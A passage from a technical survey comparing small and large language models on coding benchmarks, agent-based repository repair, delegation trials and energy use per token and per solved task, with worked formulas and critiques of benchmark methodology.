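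On OJBench, a harder set of contest problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 38.6%, compared with 55.0% for the 744B model GLM-5 and 58.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose size is not public. A 3B model that writes tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning may also use more energy than a larger model that answers briefly.

### Completing everyday code

Contest problems are precisely stated and reward clever algorithms, but much everyday programming means filling gaps in half-written files. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,800 new tasks in six languages, based on patterns in over a billion completion requests from developers. Three older language models wrote the tasks, and the team discarded any that closely resembled public benchmarks. The tasks average 58 lines including the surrounding code, compared with 12 for HumanEval and 7 for MBPP.

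In tests by Kumarappan and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B solved 18.0% of the tasks, against 43.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose size is not public, and 43.3% for the far larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three models date from April 2026, which makes this a rare comparison within one generation. The difference of about 25 points may still be too large, because every answer was capped at 800 tokens, and a model that starts by reasoning can use up that allowance before it writes any code. Formatting probably lowered some models' scores too. Mistral Medium 3.5's C# answers had zero similarity to the reference solutions, and it is hard to believe that a model that scored 32.1% overall cannot write C#. Even a generous correction would leave the 27B model well behind, but the exact gap is unreliable.

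### Repairing one-line bugs

*How Small is Enough?* (August 2025) tested program repair on QuixBugs, a set of 40 short algorithms in Python and Java, each with a bug on one line. Every prompt included two worked repairs, one of them from QuixBugs. Microsoft's Phi-3 (3.8B parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, both from 2024, each fixed 38 of the Python bugs and 29 of the Java bugs. The better of the two "large" models, OpenAI's 12B Codex from 2021, fixed 39 and 30. The other, the 20B GPT-NeoX from 2022, fixed 20 and 6.

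Both of these larger models have fewer than 40B parameters, so they count as small here. The study shows 3B to 4B models catching up with a 12B model about three years older, but it does not show them matching large models of their own time.

The scoring also hides differences. Each model generated 200 candidate repairs per bug, and a bug counted as fixed if any of them passed the tests. For a model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success is

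$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98 .$$

A model that succeeds on half its attempts would score nearly 100%, so the scores of two models that differ 25-fold in reliability can differ by a single bug. Like any pass@k score with a large k, the repair rate is useful only to someone whose tests can identify a working candidate. The Kyushu University team also warns that the models may have seen the QuixBugs solutions in training. The bugs have been public since 2017.

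### Fewer bits per parameter

The same study measured what quantization does to repair. This table gives the number of Python bugs fixed, out of 40, with a dash where the model was too large for a 24 GB card:

| Model | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 35 | 38 | 37 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 27 | 30 | 28 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 38 | 34 | 34 | 32 |
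| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 38 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | – | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | – | – | 38 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | – | – | – | 35 |

For the four models with a 32-bit result, the 8-bit versions fixed an average of 0.25 fewer bugs than the 32-bit versions, and the 4-bit versions fixed 11.25 fewer. The 4-bit average is misleading because the 3B model, which went from 38 fixes to none, accounts for most of the 45 lost fixes. The other three models lost an average of 2.3. Smaller and larger models from the same family still worked at 4 bits, so a faulty conversion of the 3B model is a more likely cause than a general limit of 4-bit storage. Whatever the cause, users should test the exact quantized file rather than rely on results for the original model.

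With 200 attempts per bug, quantization to 8 bits could make single attempts far less reliable without changing these counts much, so the table doesn't show that 8 bits are harmless. It also doesn't settle whether to run a larger model with fewer bits or a smaller one with more on a device with little memory. The 14B model at 4 bits and the 7B model at 8 bits both need about 6.7 GB, and they fixed 38 and 39 bugs, respectively.

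### Summarizing code

The most striking size ratio comes from Garg, Gaba and colleagues (2026), in *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models with 60M to 150M parameters to describe Python functions in words and compared them with three much larger models that had no such training. The emissions are grams of CO₂ equivalent per query:

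| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-small 60M | 3.83 | 0.68 | 0.0056 g |
| CodeParrot-small 110M | 25.60 | 0.43 | 0.0055 g |
| TinyCodeLM 150M | 24.21 | 0.41 | 0.0973 g |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.77 | 0.33 | 0.72 g |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.57 | 0.18 | 2.17 g |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 671B | 11.27 | 0.24 | 3.66 g |

Garg and colleagues conclude that small models can replace large ones for this task with up to 660 times lower emissions. On scores alone, the 110M-parameter model does far better than a 671B-parameter model from 2025.

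BLEU and ROUGE-L, however, measure overlap with a reference text. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the reference, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Return the sum of the list". The false summary "Return the product of the list" shares five of its six words, while the correct "Adds up all the numbers" shares only "the". Fine-tuning teaches a model the wording and length of the reference texts, which raises both scores even if its descriptions are no more accurate. An untuned model loses points for explaining the function in its own words. The two measures also rank models differently. CodeT5-small has the worst BLEU score of the six models but the best ROUGE-L score. Code completion has the same problem. Kumarappan and colleagues found that Mistral Medium 3.5's completions were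 closer to the reference than GPT-5.5's in five of six languages, yet passed the tests less often overall.

The large models also showed signs of not running properly. In the same study, Qwen3-235B-A22B solved 29.8% of HumanEval, less than half the score Hasan and colleagues measured for a 7B model from 2024. The fine-tuned models were even worse at writing code, scoring 12.8% at best. A fair test of summarization would require fine-tuning a larger model on the same data and having programmers check whether each description is true.

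The emissions are not a like-for-like comparison either. Garg and colleagues measured the small models with software, but calculated the large ones from an estimate of 4.32 g for a 100-token answer by the 175B GPT-3, scaled by active parameters and an assumed 400 tokens per summary. For DeepSeek-R1, with 37B active parameters, this gives

$$\frac{4.32}{100 \times 175} \times 37 \times 400 \approx 3.65 \text{ g}.$$

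The same formula predicts 0.011 g for the 110M model, twice its measured value, and 0.015 g for the 150M model, less than a sixth of its measured value. The 660-fold saving is therefore unreliable. A saving of roughly a hundredfold is still plausible, since DeepSeek-R1 uses over 300 times as many parameters per token as the 110M model.

### Detecting copied code

Code clones are pieces of code that do the same job, either because one was copied from the other or because two programmers solved the same problem. Finding them is a classification task: the model takes two programs as input and classifies them as clones or not. Encoder models such as Microsoft's CodeBERT suit this task because they process the whole input at once and do not generate text token by token.

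Martinez-Gil (2025), in *Evaluating Small-Scale Code Models for Code Clone Detection*, fine-tuned six models of roughly 125M to 220M parameters, some of them encoders and some of other designs, on five datasets. He scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported clones that are real) with recall (the share of real clones that the model reports):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

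The best F1 was 0.905 on BigCloneBench, a large Java collection, and between 0.900 and 0.978 on three other datasets. UniXCoder had the best average, 0.937. On programs from Google's Code Jam contest, all six models scored 1.000. Martinez-Gil attributes this to sufficient training but says an unknown feature of the dataset may have made the task easy. He also does not know whether the models had seen test data in their original training.

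A model can also get a high F1 without telling clones from non-clones. On a set of student submissions, CodeBERT had a recall of 1.000 and a precision and accuracy of 0.667, which gives an F1 of 0.80. A program that always answered "clone" would get the same scores. Across the datasets, the models had most trouble with code that looks alike but behaves differently, which is often the case a maintainer most needs to catch. Martinez-Gil tested no large model, so his results support the claim that a model of this size can be good enough, but not that it matches a larger one. He suggests letting the small model decide the easy cases and passing the doubtful ones to a larger model.

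### Why small models can tie

Small and large models can tie on saturated or leaked tests, but those ties disappear on new problems. Ties can be real when the task needs only a narrow output, such as a yes-or-no answer. A clone detector makes one decision per pair of programs, while a model that writes a 200-token function has 200 chances to make a mistake. If each token is acceptable with a probability of 99.9%, and errors are independent, the whole function is correct 82% of the time. At 99.5% per token, it is correct 37% of the time. The independence assumption is crude, but the calculation shows how a difference too small to notice in a yes-or-no answer can become a large gap in a longer program.

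Task-specific tuning works in a similar way, because a model that does only one job can use all its parameters for it. A developer could tune a large model for the same job, so a tie between a tuned small model and an untuned large one doesn't show that they are equally capable. The tie can still justify using the small model if the score measures what the user needs. Clone detection scores meet that condition when the code pairs resemble the training data and a person reviews the results, but summarization scores don't meet it until someone has checked whether the descriptions are true.

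The QuixBugs tie holds only against models from 2021 and 2022, and only for users who can test 200 candidates. VibeThinker-3B's tie on the LeetCode contests is the most convincing, because the problems were new, the site ran the code against hidden tests, and the 397B model was only a few months old. That result applies to short algorithmic problems with exact statements, and the lower OJBench score shows that it does not extend to the hardest of them.

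## Benchmarks on changes to whole repositories

Repository issues are often vaguer than contest problems, and the model must first find the code to change. Some small models now come close to much larger ones on this work too, but they have around 30B parameters and were heavily trained for it.

### How an agent resolves an issue

The agent framework first gives the model the issue text and a list of tools. The model replies with one action, such as a search for a function name. The framework runs the action in an isolated copy of the repository and adds the output to the history, which the model reads before writing its next action. In a typical run, the model finds the relevant code, reproduces the fault, edits a few files, runs some tests and submits the changes. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured averages of 66 to 77 steps per issue with fine-tuned 4B and 30B-A3B models.

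An early mistake stays in the history and can mislead every later step. In one run that Han and colleagues describe, on an issue in the web framework Django, the agent settled on the wrong part of the code and kept searching and testing there until it had nearly used up its steps. Agents can also recover, for instance when a failing test exposes a bad edit. Suppose each of n steps goes wrong with probability e, and the agent later repairs a share c of its mistakes. If mistakes are independent and a single unrepaired one ruins the run, the chance of success is

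$$\bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n .$$

In a hypothetical task with 70 steps and a 5% error rate per step, an agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes would succeed 70% of the time, while one that repairs 60% would succeed 24% of the time. This is how two models that perform similarly on single functions can differ widely on repositories.

Long histories also cause errors. *SWE-AGILE* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a dense model from 2025. The model solved 12.4% of SWE-bench Verified when the history kept its reasoning from every step, and 15.8% when the framework discarded the reasoning after each step. Without its earlier reasoning, however, the model had to work out the situation again each time, using about 1,075 tokens of reasoning per step. Lian and colleagues therefore trained it to keep its last few steps of reasoning in full and replace older reasoning with a short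 digest. Success rose to 21.5%, compared with 14.8% after ordinary training on the same 2,200 runs. Some of that gain may come from the detailed reasoning that a 235B model had written into the training runs rather than from the digests.

### A 27B model and an older 397B model

The best-known evidence for parity is the tie on SWE-bench Verified between Qwen3.6-27B and the older Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Alibaba Cloud also compared the two on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, and on Terminal-Bench, which consists of jobs done through a command line. A second announcement from the same month gives scores for the 27B model of the older series:

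| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% | 52.5% | 59.3% |

Within the same series, the 27B model practically tied with the 397B model on both sets of repository issues (the first two columns). Newer training therefore cannot fully explain the newer 27B model's tie with the 397B model. The two sizes from the same series differed clearly only on Terminal-Bench, by 11 points, and the newer 27B model beat the 397B model there by almost 7.

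One explanation is that 27B total parameters are enough for issues of this kind. The 27B model is also dense, so it uses more parameters per token than the 397B model, which helps. The other explanation is that SWE-bench Verified has become a poor measure. The best score in Thinking Machines' July 2026 comparison, *Inkling-NVFP4*, was 95.0%. A model with that score must have passed at least 57 of the roughly 82 problems in which OpenAI had found serious flaws. Some of those flaws may be harmless, but a model can also pass a faulty test because it saw the fix in training.

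Alibaba ran these tests itself, in its own agent framework. It also corrected some faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and re-ran the other models on the corrected set. This is fair to all the models, but it makes the scores hard to compare with scores reported elsewhere. The public set has about 730 tasks, so each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the 2.6-point lead of Qwen3.6-27B over the 397B model could be due to chance.

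### Qwen3.8-27B and its contemporaries

In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released another dense 27B model. It scored 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.5% for Qwen3.6-27B, and 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 63.4%. On DeepSWE 1.1, a newer set of software tasks, the score rose from 13.3% to 42.2%. These gains came from four months of better training, with no increase in model size.

Qwen's table also puts the model 8 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model of undisclosed size, on SWE-bench Pro. This comparison is unsound because Qwen ran its own models on the corrected tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent framework, but used the officially reported score of 53.4% for Opus 4.6. Correcting faulty tasks tends to raise scores, so Opus 4.6 was probably at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 still scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (78.2%) and on NL2Repo-Bench (47.6% against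 42.3%), which requires writing a whole repository from a description.

A better comparison is with the largest model of the same series, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95B of them active. Qwen published its scores that month, along with those of three leading models of undisclosed size that were available by then:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8 2.4T-A95B | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
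|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7% | 67.7% | 69.2% | 64.6% | 80.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2% | 56.6% | 59.0% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 42.3% | 55.9% | 69.4% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0% | 86.6% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 84.6% |

The first three rows compare the two Qwen models under nearly the same conditions, with the same framework and, on SWE-bench Pro, the same corrected tasks. The 27B model trails by 6 points on SWE-bench Pro and by about 14 on the other two benchmarks. Even the 6-point gap is more than twice its standard error. The difference on Qwen's in-house benchmark was under 2 points (79.0% against 80.7%), but nobody outside the company can examine those tasks.

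The models in the Terminal-Bench row were run in different frameworks. The 27B model ran in Terminus and the 2.4T model in Claude Code, so part of the gap between them may come from the framework. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also ran in a version of Terminus, and both scored about 12 points higher than the 27B model. For SWE-bench Pro, Qwen states in its notes that all baselines were evaluated on the corrected tasks, but Thinking Machines had listed exactly the same scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Qwen seems to have copied these scores from published figures, and re-running those models on the corrected tasks might well raise them.

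### Independent scores and Inkling 2 Mini

Qwen3.8-27B's August score of 52 was on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The index combined nine tests, only two of them mainly about code. By November the company had moved to a harder version. Artificial Analysis reports in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) that the same model scored 20 on this version, against 28 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, whose size is not public. The 27B model also cost $3.53 per task to run, against $0.15 for Luna, partly because it reasons at such length. These prices include margins and depend on the provider, but they give reason not to assume that a small model is cheap.

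Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November 2026, also scored 20. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4B parameters, of which 3.4B are active, and it takes up about 20 GB. Unusually, it runs the middle half of its layers three times for every token, so it does as much arithmetic as a model with 5.4B active parameters without needing more memory. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports 48.2% on DeepSWE 1.1, the best result of any open model under 100B. That is 6 points above Qwen3.8-27B and 8 below the 2.4T Qwen model released three months earlier. The company cautions that test setups vary by model, so the 6-point lead is uncertain.

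Thinking Machines also found that the repeated layers improve reasoning but don't let a model store more facts, a capacity that depends mostly on total parameters. This limit may matter less when an agent works in a repository, where it can look up much of what it needs, than when a model answers a question without tools.

Two coding benchmarks can also rank the same two models in opposite orders, so a tie on one is weak evidence of a tie on another. The company's much larger Inkling 2 Small scored 25% on FrontierCode 2.0, against 11% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 13%, against 30% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

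### Where success falls

Size alone does not predict success, even among models with around 30B parameters. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 73.4% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 52.0% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 17.4% for Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher than Qwen3.5-27B on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its low SWE-bench score therefore probably reflects a lack of training for the kind of issues in SWE-bench, or a poor fit with Alibaba's framework, more than a general weakness at programming.

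Han and colleagues collected results that show how much that training can improve a model's score. As released, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a dense model from 2024, solved 9.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 61.4% after another team trained it on agent runs and with reinforcement learning, though that test used a different framework.

To see the effect of size, one has to hold the training recipe fixed. Three studies allow this to some degree. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, trained models of 1.7B and 4B on 400,000 recorded runs of a larger model. Lian and colleagues applied their digest method to Qwen3 models of 8B and 14B. Han and colleagues used 60,000 synthetic issues and then reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models of 4B and 30B-A3B. These are their scores on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue:

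| Parameters | Olmedo | Lian and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.6% | – | – |
| 4B | 26.8% | – | 38.9% |
| 8B | – | 21.5% | – |
| 14B | – | 30.1% | – |
| 30B-A3B | – | – | 63.5% |

The larger model scores higher in every column. Across columns, however, the 4B model from Han and colleagues scores higher than a 14B model that had far less training. Reinforcement learning later raised the 8B model's score to 24.1%, still well below that of the 4B model.

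Success falls steeply from 30B-A3B to 4B, though these figures show no sharp threshold. With the same training recipe, the larger model solves nearly two thirds of the issues and the smaller one under two fifths. Without special training, Qwen3 4B solved 4.0% of issues in Olmedo's comparison, and general models of up to 4B solved almost none in SWEnergy, a study of agents' energy use. The 4B model of Han and colleagues was also not much quicker than the 30B-A3B model. It took about as many steps and 18.7 minutes per issue, against 22.4.

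Olmedo's 4B model solved 60.2% of issues at least once in 100 attempts, but someone would still have to pick out the working fixes. Han and colleagues tried to select at each step instead. The model proposes several actions, a trained evaluator scores them, and the framework carries out only the best. This raised the 30B-A3B model's score from 63.5% to 71.2%, close to the 74.2% they list for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (2025) in the same framework. The 4B model gained only 1.8 points, to 40.7%, presumably because it proposed good actions less often.

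These guided scores may be too high. In Han and colleagues' formulas, the criteria for judging actions depend on the issue, the repository and the test suite. If that suite includes the hidden tests, the agent gets help that no real user could give it.

### Unreliable tool calls

An agent can also fail before anyone judges its code. Jain (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describes attempts from July to October 2026 to make open models work in coding agents. Some models described a command in prose instead of calling the tool, and some dropped characters when copying long file paths. Other faults were in the gateway, the program that passes messages between agent and model. In one case it overwrote pieces of a tool call as they arrived instead of joining them.

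Gemma 4 26B-A4B received 492 requests that offered tools. It answered 294 with a valid tool call and stopped without one on 144, and the rest have no usable record. A stop can be the right response when the work is finished, so the 144 are not all failures. Of 2,816 logged turns with several models, 154 ended in one of four common errors, such as an empty reply or a broken connection, which is a clearer measure of failure. At that rate, a run of 70 steps would have about four such errors.

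Fixing the software around a model can matter as much as changing the model. In one series of 12 checks with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is well above the size range of small models, the number passed rose from 2 to 12 as Jain revised the configuration.

### Delegating the writing to a small model

Jain also tested dividing the work between a large model and a small one. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of 2026, read the repository and wrote instructions. A small model on a local machine then wrote the code, and Opus inspected it and applied it if it was acceptable. Hidden tests then checked the result. In the comparison condition, Opus did everything itself.

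The evidence comes only from Jain's own records, and nobody else can check the results because Jain has not released the tasks, tests, or logs. Jain is also developing commercial software for self-hosted models, which would be a reason to favor small models, but the results were mostly unfavorable to them.

The first experiment had five kinds of TypeScript task, with three trials of each per condition. The worker was Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B (2025), quantized to about 3 bits. Opus alone passed 15 of 15 trials. Delegation passed 12 of 15, and a variant in which Opus could split the work into several packages passed 14 of 15. With so few trials, the differences could easily be chance. In two of the four failures, the gateway had cut off instructions at 1,800 characters, so those failures may not reflect the worker's ability. An AI assistant helped to write the hidden tests, and Jain saved them to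 version control only after the last session, so later changes to the scoring cannot be ruled out.

For the second experiment, Jain fixed the tasks and tests in advance and set much stricter rules. The tasks used 15 small synthetic repositories, with three sessions on each. In each session, the worker had one attempt, 120 seconds and 4,096 tokens of output, and it had to return its code in an exact format. Opus alone passed all 45 sessions. When Opus delegated to NVIDIA's Nemotron Cascade 2 (2026), which has about 30B parameters with 3B active, 12 of 45 sessions passed, including one in which Opus rewrote the code. All 12 came from five of the tasks. In a later round with Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, now at 4 bits, none passed.

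| Outcome of delegated sessions | Nemotron Cascade 2 | Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | 12 | 0 |
| Rejected for changed parameters | 13 | 26 |
| Rejected for invalid format | 4 | 13 |
| Rejected by Opus after inspection | 8 | 5 |
| Ran out of time | 6 | 0 |
| Cancelled or never reviewed | 2 | 1 |

Every failure came before the hidden tests could reject worker code that Opus had applied. The experiment therefore measured whether a small model could meet this procedure's requirements, and only partly whether it could write working code.

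The most common reason for rejection was a changed parameter name. The unfinished functions marked unused parameters with a leading underscore, as in "_entries", and the workers often dropped it when they filled in the functions. This is harmless to any code that passes its arguments in order, but an automatic check rejected the result because the name had changed. Jain later ran the hidden tests on the 36 programs rejected for this reason alone, without changing them, and 19 passed. If Opus had accepted all 19, the scores would have risen considerably, but only to 19 of 45 for Nemotron and 12 of 45 for Qwen3-Coder.

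Jain also replaced 16 sessions that a spending limit on the Claude subscription had stopped before any model ran, although the written protocol required keeping every scheduled session. If those sessions count as failures, the scores become 37 of 45 for Opus alone and 8 of 45 with Nemotron. Replacing them seems reasonable, since the spending limit had nothing to do with either model's performance, and the gap is large either way.

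Delegation did not save money on the large model either. At list prices, Opus cost $0.14 per passed task working alone in the first experiment and $0.20 to $0.21 when it delegated. In the second, it cost $0.15 alone and $1.31 with Nemotron, excluding electricity for the local worker. Opus still had to read the repository, explain the task and inspect the answer, incurring those costs again whenever the worker failed.

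These tasks were short, which makes the overhead look large, and the worker had no chance to correct a rejected answer. The division of labor may matter too. In *Scrouting*, another 2026 study that Jain cites, a small model explored the repository and larger models then wrote the fixes. This arrangement solved 159 of 266 tasks, while the best single large model solved 158 at about five times the cost per solved task.

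## Calculating energy per token and per solved task

The size of the model, the speed of the computer's memory and the computer's power draw are enough to estimate joules per token. Energy per solved task also depends on how many tokens each attempt takes and how often attempts succeed. Prices per task, like those in Jain's delegation trials, are a poor guide to electricity use.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

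A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, it processes the whole prompt at once, so the processor can use each parameter it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt. Each token needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this phase runs.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the processor fetches all the active parameters again and does only two operations with each parameter, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of this phase while data arrives from memory. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that reading the prompt draws more power than writing the answer but finishes quickly, while writing takes many steps.

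Moving a number in memory also takes far more energy than calculating with it. Xu, Xu and Mandic (2025) estimate in *TensorSLM* that an NVIDIA A100 data-center graphics processor (GPU) uses 6 to 15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to multiply a 32-bit number and 100 to 450 picojoules to move one in memory.

A model reads its prompt much faster than it writes its answer. On the DGX Spark, a desktop computer built for running models, NVIDIA measured 10,257 tokens per second for reading and 38.65 for writing with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from 2024. At those speeds, reading 53,000 tokens takes as long as writing 200. The prompt therefore adds little to the energy used when someone asks a short question and gets a long answer, and *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found its share of the total negligible. A coding agent, however, may add only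 a few hundred tokens in a single step to a history of tens of thousands. If the software rereads that history at every step instead of keeping the intermediate results, reading can use as much energy as writing.

### The bandwidth bound

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can fetch from memory. Since writing a token for a single user requires fetching all the active parameters,

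$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\text{energy per token} = \frac{\text{power}}{\text{tokens per second}} .$$

NVIDIA's *Hardware Overview* gives the DGX Spark a bandwidth of 273 GB per second and its main chip a power rating of 140 W. At 4 bits, a dense 27B model reads 13.5 GB per token and a 30B-A3B model reads 1.5 GB:

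| Model | Bits per parameter | Read per token | Maximum speed | Energy per token at 140 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 27B | 16 | 54 GB | 5 tokens/s | 28 J |
| Dense 27B | 8 | 27 GB | 10 tokens/s | 14 J |
| Dense 27B | 4 | 13.5 GB | 20 tokens/s | 6.9 J |
| 30B-A3B | 4 | 1.5 GB | 182 tokens/s | 0.8 J |

The two 4-bit models need about the same amount of memory, but the dense one uses nine times as much energy per token, because it has nine times as many active parameters.

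Real speeds are lower than this bound. At half a byte per active parameter, Llama 3.1 8B reached 57% of the bound, with 38.65 tokens per second. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, mixture-of-experts models from 2025 with 3.6B and 5.1B active parameters, reached 55% and 52% in NVIDIA's tests. The speeds are lower partly because 4-bit files average more than 4 bits per parameter. Software also affects speed. LMSYS (2025) got 49.7 tokens per second from GPT-OSS-20B on the same machine with Ollama, while NVIDIA got 82.7 with llama.cpp.

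Real power is also lower than the rating. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports figures for this chip that imply about 83 W under heavy load. Using the rated power overstates energy per token and using the maximum speed understates it, so the two errors nearly cancel. At 83 W and 55% of the maximum speed, the dense model uses 7.5 J per token and the 30B-A3B model uses 0.8 J. Neither estimate includes losses in the power supply.

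Software can beat the bound by getting several tokens from one read. In speculative decoding, a fast helper predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass. A user in *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B optimizations on single Spark*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports 38 to 40 tokens per second from a dense 27B model writing code, about twice the bound. The same model reached only 23 to 25 in chat, where the next words are presumably harder to predict.

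### Quantization, context and idle power

Halving the bits per parameter halves the bytes to read, and the table assumes that it also halves the energy. That assumption holds only if the processor can use the smaller numbers efficiently. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (Arya and Simmhan, 2025) found that the quantization software it tested slowed Llama 3.1 8B on an embedded board and that the 4-bit version used more energy than the 16-bit one, because converting the numbers back took extra work.

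A longer context increases the amount of data a model reads from memory for each new token. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache and reads the whole cache each time it generates a token. For Qwen2.5-7B, a dense model from 2024, the cache takes about 57 kB per token at 16 bits, so an agent's history of 60,000 tokens adds 3.4 GB to every read. That is modest compared with roughly 15 GB of 16-bit parameters, but it nearly doubles the data read if the parameters are quantized to 4 bits and take up only 3.8 GB. Quantizing the parameters alone therefore cuts the data read by a smaller proportion in long agent runs than in short ones.

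A local machine also uses electricity while idle. If it draws 140 W while generating tokens for six minutes of every hour and 30 W for the rest, it uses 14 watt-hours per hour for generation and 27 while idle, which almost triples the energy per token. The idle energy counts toward the model only if the owner would otherwise switch the machine off, so it doesn't count for a plant PC that runs all day anyway.

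### Sharing one read among many users

A data center can write tokens for many users at once. This is called batching. The processor fetches a parameter once and uses it for every request in the batch, so with b requests to a dense model,

$$\text{bytes read per token} = \frac{\text{bytes of parameters}}{b} + \text{bytes of one request's cache} .$$

Batching does not shrink the cache term, because each user has a different history. It also saves little energy when the model reads prompts, since a long prompt already keeps the arithmetic units busy.

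Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, turned this into a formula for joules per written token. For Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits on NVIDIA's GH200 server processor, they fitted

$$e = 0.0123 + 0.119\,q_w + 0.180\,q_{KV} + 139.6\,\tau ,$$

where q_w is the parameter term above in gigabytes, q_KV is the cache term in gigabytes, and τ is the time per token in seconds, counted over the whole batch. Across three models and two kinds of processor, each with its own fitted constants, the average prediction for every new test condition was within 3.73% of the measurement. These predictions used the measured time, so on its own the formula cannot forecast the energy of a machine nobody has tested.

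For a model with about 14 GB of parameters, the parameter term is 0.42 J per token with 4 users and 0.05 J with 32. The cache for a 16,000-token history adds 0.17 J per token in both cases. With 32 users and histories of this length, the cache accounts for about three times as much energy as the parameters.

Niu and colleagues caution that the formula does not cover mixture-of-experts models, because different users' tokens need different experts. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B picks 8 of 256 experts for each token and always uses one more, according to Classmethod's *A new champion among partner LLMs for DGX Spark*. If the picks were random, a batch of 32 tokens would need

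$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{256}\right)^{32} \approx 64\%$$

of the experts. That is 2% per token, against 3.1% for a token processed alone. A batch of 32 cuts a dense model's parameter reading per token 32-fold, but it cuts the reading of these experts by only about a third. Much larger batches help, because once the batch uses every expert, further tokens add no new reading.

### Why a small local model can use more energy

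Yang and Armour served seven model configurations on a computer with eight H100 data-center GPUs, first in large batches and then one request at a time. Without batching, energy per token was 6.6 times as high on average, and up to 18.5 times as high, because speed fell 11-fold while power fell by only a third.

Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 2025 model, used roughly 3 J per token when it processed requests in batches. Google's production figures, cited by Yang and Armour, put total energy at about 1.7 times that of the active processors once host computers, spare capacity and cooling are included, which brings the hosted model to about 5 J. The dense 27B model on a desktop needs about 7 J, although it has less than an eighth of the total parameters, because each memory read serves only one user. The 30B-A3B model still uses far less than the hosted one, at 0.8 J. A small local model therefore saves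 energy per token only if it reads few enough bytes to offset the lack of batching.

Local users can batch too, if they have several tasks to run at once. In *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-int4-AutoRound*, a forum test on four linked DGX Sparks, total speed rose from 37 tokens per second with one user to 94 with four users.

### From energy per token to energy per solved task

The energy of an attempt, E, is the number of tokens written times the energy per token, plus the energy for reading the prompts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a perfect checker stops the process at the first success. The second attempt takes place only if the first one fails, the third only if both fail, and so on. The expected energy is

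$$E + (1-p)E + (1-p)^2E + \dots = \frac{E}{p} .$$

If the user gives up after a fixed number of attempts, some tasks stay unsolved, but the total energy divided by the number of solved tasks is still E/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses the same formula with money in place of energy.

A small model S uses less energy per solved task than a large model L when

$$\frac{E_S}{p_S} < \frac{E_L}{p_L}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{E_S}{E_L} < \frac{p_S}{p_L} .$$

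At break-even, a model that uses a third of the energy per attempt has to succeed a third as often.

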